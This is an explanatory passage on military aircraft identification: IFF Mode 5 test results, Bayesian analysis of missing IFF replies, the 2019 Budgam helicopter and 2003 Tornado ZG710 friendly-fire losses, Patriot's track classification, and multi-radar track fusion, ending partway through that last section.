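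Mode 5 makes missing replies from friendly aircraft less common, but its lethal interrogation cannot get a reply from a transponder that has no power or no valid key, or whose antennas cannot receive the challenge. Mode 5 still has no reply that means "foe", and it does not help identify airliners.

### Mode 5 in tests and in service

Each US military service developed or bought its own Mode 5 equipment, and DOT&E began overseeing the work in 2006 because it feared that the different systems would not work together. Bad weather cut short a major test in fiscal 2012, leaving DOT&E with too little data for a full assessment. In June 2013, US and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties in a two-week test off the US East Coast. The equipment worked together across platforms including F-15 and F-16 fighters, several helicopters and the Army's Sentinel radar.

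The two main air defense systems, Patriot and Aegis, did less well. DOT&E found deficiencies in how both challenged aircraft and concluded that neither could make full use of lethal interrogation. The Aegis ship could not join the test on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The Navy later corrected them. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the data link that Western units use to share tracks, because the services had adopted different versions of the message standard. One unit could therefore confirm that an aircraft was friendly but be unable to send that result directly to the unit about to fire.

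The services planned to correct these problems with new software over several years and to declare Mode 5 fully operational in fiscal 2020. Public documents do not establish how reliably it works now. Unlike the 2014 report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate Mode 5 entry among its Navy programs. Its Aegis entry covers reliability problems with the ships' displays and radar but not lethal interrogation, so it does not show whether the Navy has fixed the deficiency.

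Work on IFF continues. HigherGov's *Combat Identification*, a summary of an Air Force budget line, describes a Mode 5 upgrade across the fleet and the development of a further version, Mark XIIB. In January 2026, the Navy awarded BAE Systems $62 million to set up testing and repair for the interrogator on its E-2D radar aircraft, according to Seapower (2026). Neither source gives the share of aircraft with working Mode 5 equipment. There is even less evidence on allied programs. The 2013 test included allied aircraft and European-made equipment, but DOT&E's public list of systems that worked together names only American ones.

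The 2026 report does include results for two systems that support IFF. One is the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a Navy network through which ships and aircraft share radar and IFF measurements. Exercises with two ships in March 2025 revealed performance problems in the network and Aegis, but the public account does not specify whether these involved IFF. Mechanical and electrical trouble aboard one of the ships, the cruiser USS *Chosin*, shortened the test. The Navy does not expect to finish testing the current version of the network until fiscal 2028.

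The other is the Key Management Infrastructure, which produces and distributes cryptographic keys for IFF and many other systems. In tests of a new version between October 2024 and January 2025, users could order, generate and transfer keys. But an upgrade broke the network connections used to deliver keys, and DOT&E judged the system "not operationally suitable" because of widespread problems with support, training and maintenance. The published results do not show that any aircraft flew without a valid key. If one did, its crew might not know, at least with the older Mode 4 equipment, because the caution light stays off when the key is out of date.

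## What a missing IFF reply does and does not prove

A missing IFF reply is evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because friendly aircraft usually reply and enemy aircraft almost never do. But it is weaker evidence than it seems when friendly transponders often fail or friendly aircraft greatly outnumber attackers. The crew's screen doesn't show the failure rate or the ratio of friendly aircraft to attackers.

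### From a missing reply to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two numbers. It follows from simple counting. Suppose a crew challenges *H* hostile tracks and *N* friendly ones. The number of hostile tracks that give no reply will be about *H* × P(no reply | hostile), where P(no reply | hostile) is the probability that a hostile aircraft gives no valid reply. The number of silent friendly tracks will be about *N* × P(no reply | friend). Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a silent track is hostile:

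odds of hostile after no reply = odds before × P(no reply | hostile) / P(no reply | friend)

Odds of 1 to 40 mean one hostile track for every 40 friendly ones, which is a probability of 1 in 41.

The Defense Science Board compared some 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by one aircraft) in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, and put the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to one. As an illustration, suppose that 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to reply and that no enemy ever replies. The fraction in the formula is then 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, so odds of 1 to 4,000 become 1 to 40. The chance that the track is hostile is still only about 2 percent, because for each attacker, 40 of the 4,000 friendly aircraft also fail to reply.

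The odds that a silent track is hostile depend heavily on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If 10 percent failed, the odds would be 1 to 400, and if only one in 1,000 failed, they would be 1 to 4. With an unreliable IFF system, crews see more silent tracks and have less reason to suspect any one of them.

The formula also leaves out airliners, which cannot answer in the encrypted modes. If there were ten airliners in the area for every attacker, the crew in the example would have 50 harmless silent tracks, not 40, for each hostile one, unless it used the airliners' unencrypted codes to exclude them.

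### Adding the flight profile

Crews also look at what a track is doing. Suppose every attacker flies straight at the place the battery is defending, and one friendly aircraft in 20 does the same. Only two of the 40 silent friendly aircraft then fit the profile, so the odds that the track is hostile rise to 1 to 2, or a one in three chance. If only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 fits, the odds are 25 to 1, or about a 96 percent chance.

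How strongly a flight path suggests an attack therefore depends on where it is flown. Few friendly pilots have a reason to fly fast and straight at a battery from enemy territory, but near an airbase, returning aircraft routinely descend toward the runway the battery protects. If half of all friendly aircraft in the area fit the profile, 20 silent friendly aircraft remain for each attacker, and the chance that the track is hostile is below 5 percent.

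The crew needs to know how many of the friendly aircraft that do not reply fit the attack profile, and that share may be much higher than the share among all friendly aircraft. An electrical failure can disable the transponder, radio and navigation equipment together, and the pilot may well head home by the shortest route. Suppose one in 1,000 friendly aircraft normally fits the profile, but one in ten of those with dead transponders does. Four of the 40 silent friendly aircraft then fit it, and the chance that the track is hostile is 20 percent. A crew that treated the missing reply and the flight profile as independent evidence would calculate 96 percent.

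### Counting the same evidence twice

A crew that gets no reply will naturally challenge the aircraft again, and this is worth doing because a reply would probably save a friendly aircraft. A second missing reply, though, adds little to the case for firing. A transponder without power fails every challenge for the same reason, so the crew learns nothing new about it by repeating the challenge. A crew that multiplied the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 100 for each missing reply would wrongly raise them from 1 to 40 after the first to 2.5 to 1 after the second and 250 to 1, or more than 99 percent, after the third.

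Some failures are temporary, as when a wing blocks the antenna during a turn. Suppose half of the missing replies from friendly aircraft have temporary causes like this and half have lasting ones. Almost all the aircraft with temporary problems will reply to a second challenge, which leaves about 20 silent friendly aircraft for each attacker. The odds that a silent aircraft is an attacker rise to about 1 to 20, and further challenges don't raise them any more.

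A second check is more useful if it would not fail for the same reason as the first. Another unit's interrogator helps if the first had the wrong codes, but not if the aircraft's transponder is dead. A radio call to the aircraft works despite a dead transponder, and a call to the control tower does not depend on any equipment aboard the aircraft.

Crews can make a similar mistake with automatic classification. Suppose software weighs a track's speed, route and missing IFF reply, correctly calculates odds of 1 to 2 that the track is hostile, and marks it as a possible enemy. The operator sees the mark, notices that the aircraft has not answered IFF, and takes this as confirmation. Counting the missing reply a second time multiplies the odds by 100, to 50 to 1, or 98 percent, when the evidence supports only 33 percent. A hostile label from another unit carries the same risk if that unit relied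 on a missing reply from the same transponder. If the software or the other unit did not use IFF, the missing reply is new evidence and the crew should count it. The operator usually cannot tell from the label alone whether IFF was used.

### Why rare failures still kill

Most friendly aircraft that fail to reply to IFF survive because several other things must also go wrong before a battery fires. But in the 2003 campaign, Patriot units may have observed friendly flights as many as 2.5 million times. If each observation had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shot at a friendly aircraft, the expected number of such shots would be 2.5. If the observations were also independent, the chance of at least one would be about 92 percent. They were not independent, since many units could observe the same aircraft with a dead transponder. This affects how the accidents cluster but does not change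 the expected number.

In 2003, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Peacetime tests are too small to reveal a risk of that size. The June 2013 test of Mode 5 involved 272 sorties. At the 2003 rate, it would have had little more than a 1 percent chance of including even one shootdown. Exercises can reveal the common failures that contribute to accidents, as they did with Mode 4, but a crew can go through years of exercises without seeing those failures combine.

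### Choosing the starting odds

The ratio of 4,000 to one is a rough guide to what a Patriot crew faced at any given moment, because one sortie may produce several tracks on a battery's screen or none. The nine missiles include only those that threatened areas Patriot was assigned to defend, and all were ballistic missiles, whose steep, fast paths set them apart from most aircraft. Patriot had no assigned role against enemy aircraft in that campaign, though it could engage anti-radiation missiles in self-defense. For a track that might be either a jet or an anti-radiation missile, the relevant starting odds are the ratio of jets to anti-radiation missiles, which the Defense Science Board's summary does not give.

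A 30-day average also doesn't show the hours in which attacks came. Over the Sicilian beachheads on 11 July 1943, enemy aircraft outnumbered the American transports by more than three to one. If a gunner starts from 3 to 1 odds that an aircraft is hostile, even weak evidence makes a strong case for firing. But a gunner who knew when the transports were due would have started from very different odds at that time.

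### When firing on a missing reply is justified

Firing can be the better choice even when the probability that a track is hostile is low. As before, firing is better when that probability is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*), or equivalently when the odds of hostile are greater than *F* / *L*, where *F* is the harm from shooting a friend and *L* the harm from sparing an attacker. The chance of a hit does not affect this threshold if it is the same for friends and attackers, because a missile that misses spares either one.

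| What the crew knows | Odds of hostile to friendly | Chance of hostile | Firing is better if sparing an attacker costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the campaign ratio | 1 to 4,000 | 0.025% | 4,000 times as much as shooting a friend |
| No IFF reply | 1 to 40 | 2.4% | 40 times as much |
| No reply, and a profile that 1 friend in 20 shares | 1 to 2 | 33% | Twice as much |
| No reply, and a profile that 1 friend in 1,000 shares | 25 to 1 | 96% | One twenty-fifth as much |

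If an attacker would kill 100 people in a barracks, letting it through would take 50 times as many lives as shooting down a friendly two-seat jet. Counting only lives, the crew should fire on the missing reply alone on these numbers. If the friendly aircraft would probably be a helicopter with six people aboard, the ratio falls to about 17 and the crew should hold fire. The case for firing is much stronger during a raid. With one attacker for every ten friendly aircraft, a missing reply alone raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile to 10 to 1, and firing is better even if shooting down a friend is several times as harmful as sparing an attacker.

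The harm in either case goes beyond the lives lost. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that fear of fratricide has itself constrained tactics. For example, commanders hesitate to use fighters and air defense missiles in the same area. A policy of firing on aircraft that don't reply would make that problem worse, since pilots would have to stay farther from their own batteries. Keeping fighters and missiles apart also weakens the defense, so poor identification harms even forces that never shoot down a friend.

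The threshold also applies only if the crew must decide now. If a 30-second radio call could identify the aircraft and it is still three minutes away, the crew should call first, even if the odds already favor firing.

### What doctrine lets a crew infer

Published US instructions generally treat an aircraft that does not reply as unidentified rather than hostile. *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual, describes the tones that the gunner of a shoulder-fired missile hears after a challenge. Two beeps mean a positive friend, which has answered in Mode 4, and one means a possible friend, which has answered in Mode 3. Many beeps mean an unknown aircraft, and no beep means that the interrogator has malfunctioned. None of the tones means hostile, and an "unknown" aircraft may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The Navy's training chapter on the Mark XII system, however, also allows the label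 "hostile" for an aircraft that does not reply.

Under weapons tight, which requires a hostile identification, a missing reply alone does not permit a shot. Under weapons free, an aircraft that does not reply loses its main protection, even though the missing reply proves nothing about it. Commanders can also make a missing reply one of several criteria for declaring a track hostile, but they do not usually publish those criteria. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), the manual shared by the US services, covers combat identification, but some of its appendices are available only on a classified network.

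In November 2001, a council of senior officers that sets requirements for all the American services ordered stronger procedures for Mode 4. The services approved the resulting procedures, the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), in December 2002, about three months before the invasion of Iraq. That left little time to train crews on them.

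### The Mi-17 at Budgam

On 27 February 2019, an Indian missile destroyed an Indian Air Force Mi-17 helicopter as it returned to Srinagar airbase in Kashmir. All six people aboard and a civilian on the ground in Budgam district died. India had bombed a target at Balakot in Pakistan the day before, and Pakistani aircraft were striking back. The air battle was about 100 kilometers from Srinagar, but the base was on high alert.

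The helicopter's IFF was off. In July 2017, Air Headquarters had ordered every aircraft north of 32 degrees latitude to keep its IFF on, and Srinagar lies north of that line. But unnamed officials told ThePrint (*IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash was caused by friendly*) that the practice at the base was to switch it off, because the transponder interfered with civil aircraft transmissions and because an enemy might use its signals to identify the aircraft in battle.

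According to the court-martial findings, the base's chief operations officer assigned an inbound object 23 kilometers away to a battery of Spyder, an Israeli-made missile system, at 10:10 a.m. A missile hit the helicopter at 10:14. ThePrint's sources said the operators believed they were firing at an unmanned aircraft. The Pioneer, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the order to fire may have followed a failure to identify the slow, low-flying target through IFF.

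If helicopters flying from Srinagar often had their IFF off, the missing reply was much weaker evidence than the 2017 order implied. The formula depends on how often friendly aircraft actually fail to reply, whatever their orders require. If nine out of ten of those helicopters had their IFF off, a missing reply would have multiplied the odds that the aircraft was hostile by only about 1.1. The flight path was little better evidence, because an armed drone attacking the base and a helicopter returning to it would both approach low and slowly. Public accounts do not establish whether the missile operators knew about the local practice. If they knew only the order, they had reason to find the missing reply alarming.

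Better evidence was available on the ground. Air traffic control was in contact with the helicopter and knew it was returning, ThePrint's sources said, and the regional command center that monitors aircraft arriving from Pakistan had not marked it "Red", meaning enemy. The absence of a Red label did not prove that the helicopter was friendly, but the tower's information would have come close to proving it. ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper* cites sources who said the chief operations officer would have recognized the helicopter if its IFF had been on. That is probably true, but the officer could have learned the same thing by calling the tower, and four minutes passed between the assignment and the hit.

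Air traffic controllers may also have put the helicopter in danger. The Wire, citing the Hindustan Times, reported that they told the crew to return to base during the air battle, and that a senior defense official thought they should have sent the helicopter to a safer area. That would have kept it away from a battery that was expecting an attack.

The air force's court of inquiry finished in August 2019 and blamed the chief operations officer and the senior air traffic control officer. *Crash of Air Force Helicopter* (2019), a short answer by India's Ministry of Defence to a question in parliament, called the loss "mistaken fratricide" in a "war-like situation" and gave no technical cause. The two officers challenged how the air force had set up and run the inquiry. Scroll.in reported that the Armed Forces Tribunal stayed action against them in 2020. The tribunal later upheld the inquiry,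 according to Mohan's *AFT upholds court of inquiry into Srinagar chopper fratricide case of 2019*.

Thakur reported in *Group Capt dismissed for attack on own copter, day after Balakot strike* that a court martial announced its verdict on 10 April 2023, convicting the chief operations officer on five of nine charges and ordering the officer's dismissal. The convictions covered letting the helicopter take off with its IFF off, failing to monitor its position, and assigning it as a target. The court acquitted the air traffic control officer of four charges and issued a severe reprimand on a fifth. The dismissal did not take effect immediately because the head of the air force had to confirm it and the Punjab and Haryana High Court had barred the authorities from carrying out the verdict until it decided a case the chief operations officer had brought.

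One of ThePrint's sources called the loss a "system failure", which fits the reported practice at the base better than blaming two people does. If crews at Srinagar routinely switched off IFF, they knew their aircraft would not reply to a challenge, and the air force needed either to enforce its order or to make sure that every missile operator knew about the exception.

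## How software labels a radar track a missile, and the loss of Tornado ZG710

At Srinagar, people decided that an inbound object was a target, but in Patriot a computer classifies each track first and shows the crew the result as a symbol on a screen. The computer calculates far faster than an operator could, but it can compare a track only with the descriptions its engineers have stored. In March 2003, a British Tornado coming in to land matched the stored description of an anti-radiation missile.

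### From radar measurements to a symbol

A track gives an object's position, speed and heading. The computer can also work out the angle of descent from successive heights, and extend the path forward to estimate where the object will land or how close it will pass to the radar. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how Patriot calculates altitude, speed and trajectory in this way and displays its conclusions as icons. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot also used the lack of an IFF reply to identify hostile missiles.

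The computer then checks these values against stored criteria. Simplified criteria for an anti-radiation missile might be a speed within certain limits, a descent steeper than a certain angle, a path that passes close to the radar and no valid IFF reply. A track that meets all of them gets the missile symbol. Patriot's actual limits are not public.

Early labels are provisional because the computer needs time to measure movement. Suppose each position is accurate to 50 meters, so that the difference between two positions is uncertain by about 70. A jet descending at 5 degrees and 250 meters a second drops only 44 meters in two seconds, which is less than that uncertainty, so the computer can hardly detect the descent. After ten seconds the jet has dropped 218 meters and the descent is clear. A label can also change because the object's movement changes, for example when a jet levels out or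 turns toward a runway.

CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that Patriot's computers usually corrected false missile labels on their own during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A wrong label therefore endangers an aircraft mainly when the crew fires before the computer corrects it.

### Why wide criteria admit a landing jet

A classifier that relies on movement can mistake a fast jet for an anti-radiation missile because the two may move alike. The missile slows down once its motor burns out, and its speed may fall into the jet's range. Both may also descend toward the radar, the missile because it is homing on the signal and the jet because its runway lies in that direction. Tony Mason, a retired British air vice-marshal who advised a parliamentary inquiry into the Tornado's loss, told CBS News that missiles and planes are so different that it was hard to imagine a system confusing them,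 but this kind of classifier has no information about their size, shape or engines.

Patriot's criteria made this overlap larger. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the British board of inquiry called them "very broad". According to McCarthy (2013) in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, this was probably because the Army stations Patriot units all over the world, and they need to recognize missiles that fly in very different ways.

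Small changes in several criteria can together greatly change the number of false labels. Suppose one friendly flight in ten meets the speed criterion at some point, one in ten meets the descent criterion and one in ten meets the heading criterion. If the three are independent, one flight in 1,000 meets them all. If engineers widen each criterion so that one flight in five meets it, eight in 1,000 meet them all. Near an airbase, however, the criteria are not independent. A jet that passes a battery as it comes in to land meets the descent and heading criteria together, so only its speed and its IFF reply may keep the software from labeling it a missile.

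The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), so tighter criteria would not have missed any, and every track labelled as one was mislabelled. But nobody could be sure of that on the third day of the war. Tight criteria depend on accurate intelligence, and they could have missed a missile that analysts had not expected. That missile might have destroyed the radar and left the troops behind it open to ballistic missiles.

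Most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew at any point in the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. This was also relevant evidence, and a track's movement could not supply it. Philip Coyle, who had directed the Pentagon's operational testing, told the newspaper that almost by definition any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. He said that if Patriot couldn't tell a missile from an airplane, its crews needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

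### Radar signatures and learned classifiers

Besides locating an aircraft, a radar with fine enough resolution can separate the reflections from its nose, wings and tail, which gives a rough profile of its length and shape. Turning engine blades and helicopter rotors also change the echo's frequency in characteristic ways. These signatures help most when a track's speed and descent angle could fit either a missile or a jet, because a gliding missile has no spinning fan and is much shorter than a jet.

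A learned classifier combines such features without hand-written limits. Engineers train it on examples whose type they know, and it gives each new track a score for each type. Somebody still has to choose the score at which a track gets the missile label. A lower threshold catches more missiles but mislabels more jets as missiles, so the old trade-off remains, though better evidence can make it less severe. Engineers can record their own side's jets from many angles, but they may have few recordings of an enemy's missiles for training.

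No armed force appears to have published an error rate from 2025 or 2026 for a fielded air defense classifier of this kind, so outsiders cannot say how much these methods have helped. Early hopes for them were too high. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) recalls that developers had turned to artificial intelligence and signature recognition to deal with Patriot's unreliable automation. Patriot and its crews together were still not reliable enough at classifying tracks. In Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Coyle calls the radar "excellent" but doubts whether the software made proper use of its data to distinguish aircraft from missiles.

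### ZG710's return to Kuwait

ZG710 was the second of two Royal Air Force Tornados flying back to Ali Al Salem airbase in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. The missile hit at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was 11:48 p.m. on 22 March in Britain, so published accounts give two dates.

Before the engines started, ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault either. The board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any interrogation after that. According to *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (Almond, 2004), radar units tracking the raid later reported that the transponder had not worked once the jet was airborne. If so, other units had evidence of a fault for much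 of the mission, but nobody told the crew. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but Main and Williams did not know they needed them.

The Patriot battery had arrived in Kuwait about a month earlier, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. Without a data link, they could not see the wider air picture. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, digital equipment would also have let them overlay the approved flight routes on the radar picture. ZG710 was following the published speeds and heights for its return, so its route was good evidence that it was friendly, but the crew had no easy way to see this.

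The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent, from about 23,000 feet according to The Times. The aircraft's flight profile now met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the display showed one coming directly at the battery. The Patriot crew challenged the track and got no reply. They then fired one missile in self-defense, which struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

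The lack of a reply to the crew's challenge was weaker confirmation of the missile label than it seemed, because the computer had already used the missing reply in choosing that label. McCarthy stresses that without Mode 1 codes or a data link, the battery's only electronic means of identification was Mode 4, which failed. The board concluded that the lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but this is true only if the Tornado's Mode 1 was still working. If the probable power failure had disabled the whole transponder, as Almond reports, loading the codes would have made no difference.

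According to The Cove, the lead Tornado's IFF worked. A crew that knew the two jets were flying as a pair could have identified ZG710 as friendly too on that basis, as doctrine permits.

### One minute, three minutes and ten seconds

Accounts of the engagement give very different times, mostly because they measure different things. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, which does not include the missile's flight. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to the destruction of the aircraft, which covers the decision, the launch, the flight and any waiting in between. The website cites no source for its figure, so it is less reliable than the Ministry's.

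Hawley puts the engagement decision at less than ten seconds but doesn't define when the timing started or stopped. This could be consistent with the board's figure of one minute if Hawley counted only the last step, in which an operator accepts or rejects a shot, and the board counted all the time the crew had available.

An MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) presentation on Patriot lists the steps of a typical engagement as 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the officer in charge to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the missile. The time for the middle step matches the board's figure well. Together the steps take 50 to 100 seconds, so three minutes would leave at least 80 seconds for the flight and for waiting.

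The Times reported that the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the missile hit. Covering 16 miles in a minute would require a speed of 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound, but the jet was slowing down to land. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) gives 16 miles as the distance to the airbase, so The Times may have combined two separate facts.

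The length of the interval affects how to read the board's finding that ZG710 would probably have been reclassified if the crew had delayed firing. As the jet continued its approach, its path would have stopped pointing at the radar. If the missile label lasted for nearly three minutes, the computer was slower to correct it than this finding suggests, and a few seconds' delay might not have been enough. But the crew would also have had longer to notice that the track was moving at the speed of a jet.

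### Eight contributory factors and no negligence

The board named the missile as the immediate cause and listed eight contributory factors without ranking them.

| Contributory factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Patriot's classification criteria | They covered missiles from all over the world and were too broad for Iraq |
| Rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles | They were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft |
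| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | Without its communications equipment, the battery lacked the wider air picture |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the batteries were or where their missiles could reach |
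| Orders and instructions | Guidance for aircrews on flying without IFF was misleading |

Five of the eight factors concern Patriot or the way the Army operated it. The board was most confident that a Mode 4 reply from the transponder would have prevented both the classification and the shot. It thought that a delay would probably have done so too, and that a crew with a wider air picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly jet with a broken IFF. It was less sure about the route, which "might" have been different if planners had considered the batteries. Because several separate changes could each have saved the aircraft, looking for a single cause is not very useful.

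The US and British governments emphasized different causes. US Central Command blamed the transponder for Patriot's mistake, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody was charged or disciplined. On the same day, Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the broad criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the failed IFF.

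In 2006 the coroner at the inquest, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable". He criticized the decision to put an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path and found the crew inadequately trained, though the board had called them fully trained. Both descriptions can be right, since a crew can complete all the training the Army requires and still not learn what a false alarm looks like. The accident could also have been avoidable without the crew being negligent, because they followed their rules and training, and the board wanted both changed.

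### Was the missile symbol the Tornado at all?

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, rejected the official explanation after studying data in an appendix to the American report. Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane* (2004) describes his argument. Postol argued that the symbol on the screen was a "ghost", a false track probably produced by interference from other Patriot radars nearby. The false track was heading for a troop encampment 15 kilometers north of the battery, and the computer had put it in Category 9, a threat level too low to mark it for engagement. A missile heading for the battery would have been in Category 1. By Postol's account, the crew fired anyway, and the interceptor found no missile and homed on the Tornado.

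Interference of this kind is physically plausible. A radar works out distance from the delay between its own pulse and the echo. If it picks up the echo of another radar's pulse, sent 100 microseconds before or after its own, it will put the object about 15 kilometers from its real position. However, Postol titled his slides on the subject *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*.

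There is good evidence that Patriot produced false tracks during the campaign. A US Army report quoted by CBS News describes "spurious" ballistic missiles at various Patriot sites throughout the theater. But the symbol on this crew's screen was for an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. The British board also had the Tornado's flight recorder and statements from both sides, and it concluded that the jet's own flight profile had met the criteria. Its explanation is therefore better supported than Postol's, although the published summary includes no track data to test his against.

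The dispute affects the remedy. Tighter criteria would help if the computer misread a real jet, but they might do nothing about a track that matched no real object. A working data link would have helped in either case, because other units could have told the crew what, if anything, was in that part of the sky.

### Warnings before the war

Patriot's problem with friendly aircraft had appeared in tests and exercises before the loss of ZG710. A Pentagon report in 1996 described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests during the early 1990s, according to CBS News, and the military later confirmed friendly fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of these exercises, a battery with simulated missiles would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation had the missiles been real. A military spokesperson told Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in an evaluation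 in March 2000, and that there were further unintended engagements in an exercise in April 2002.

These reports show that the tests included fratricides, but they don't give the cause, which could have been IFF, the crew or the software. Hawley, whose team studied documents from the official inquiries, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training, tactics or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the known errors, but nobody tested that assumption. Hawley allows that some users may have heard about the problem, but if so, they did little about it.

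More warnings came just before the loss. CBS-11 News (2004), a Texas station whose reporter Robert Riggs was with a Patriot unit during the war, found that a battery in Jordan had seen similar false missiles in the months before the invasion, and that nobody had alerted other crews or the pilots. About 12 hours before the Tornado was hit, another battery fired at a target that did not exist. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes the log: the battery had "auto engaged a spurious track", and the missile launched before the crew could override the system. That case was worse than ZG710's in that the crew never decided to fire.

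In 2006 the Army tested a major software revision meant partly to correct the faults of 2003. According to Hawley, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" in that test.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88, an American anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. The battery's self-defense rules were meant to protect it from this kind of weapon. Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003), published the day after the attack, dates it to Monday, 24 March, and the Los Angeles Times gives the same date. CBS News gives 25 March, though Riggs was at the battery and mistook the explosion for Iraqi mortar fire.

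This time the pilot had the identification problem. A lock-on warning tells a pilot that a radar is tracking the aircraft, but the pilot still has to judge whose radar it is, possibly within seconds. Coyle thought the pilot might have mistaken the Patriot radar for an Iraqi missile system's and had done the right thing. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that the Air Force insisted the pilot had not known it was a Patriot. Central Command called the two incidents "separate and distinct" and denied that they showed a failure in Patriot's ability to tell friend from foe.

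Many pilots disagreed. Trench Art, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports that some allied aircrews considered Patriot a greater danger than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. When a Patriot locked on to them, they released chaff (clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar), maneuvered hard and called a radar aircraft to get the battery to break off. This was reasonable, but hard maneuvers can interrupt IFF replies and take an aircraft off its approved route, so the battery has less evidence that it is friendly. One F-16 pilot was glad that the damaged radar was "one radar they can't target us with any more". Nine days after the attack, another Patriot battery shot down a Navy F/A-18.

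## How tracks are merged into one air picture, and the 2003 loss of a Navy F/A-18

The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link, so its crew saw only what their own radar detected. Before the F/A-18 was shot down, two batteries and a command center all had what appeared to be the same Iraqi missile on their screens, and this agreement helped persuade the soldiers to fire. Whether it should have persuaded them depends on how reports from separate radars are merged into one picture.

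### From several radars to one track

A radar measures an object's distance and direction from itself. To compare two radars' measurements, a computer converts them to positions on the same map, which requires the exact location of each radar and the exact direction it faces. An error in a radar's location shifts every object it tracks by the same distance, while an error in its direction shifts distant objects more than near ones. At 100 kilometers, an error of one degree moves an object by about 1.7 kilometers. The radars' clocks must also agree, because a jet flying at 250 meters a second covers a kilometer in four seconds.

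Two radars seldom detect an object at the same instant, so the computer moves each track forward to a common time, usually assuming that the object has kept its speed and heading. If a jet begins a hard turn of 3 g just after one radar has reported it, it will be about 500 meters from its predicted position six seconds later.

The computer then tests whether two reports are close enough to be one object. Suppose each radar's positions have a typical random error of 200 meters. The gap between two reports of the same aircraft has a typical error of √(200² + 200²), or about 280 meters. If engineers set the limit, called a gate, at three times this figure, the computer accepts that reports up to about 850 meters apart could be the same aircraft. Many systems also compare height, speed and heading. When several reports lie near several tracks, the computer looks for the set of pairs with the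 smallest total mismatch.

After the computer matches two reports, it averages them, giving more weight to the more accurate radar. If the radars have typical errors of 100 and 300 meters, the usual method gives the better one nine times as much weight, and the combined position has an error of about 95 meters. The combined position is this accurate only if the two radars' errors are independent.

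Finally, the system gives the merged track a number, so that every unit can refer to the same object, and attaches a label to that number. On Link 16, the unit with the best data on an object normally reports it, and the others display that report instead of sending their own. This keeps the screens uncluttered, but ten units may all show a symbol that comes from one unit's radar.

### One aircraft, two tracks

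Suppose a friendly jet is 100 kilometers from a Patriot battery and flying toward it. A ship nearby gets a valid IFF reply from the jet and labels its own track friendly. The battery lacks the codes and gets no reply. Its soldiers also set up their radar with a one-degree error, so its track of the jet appears 1.7 kilometers from the ship's. This is twice the 850-meter gate, so the computer keeps both tracks.

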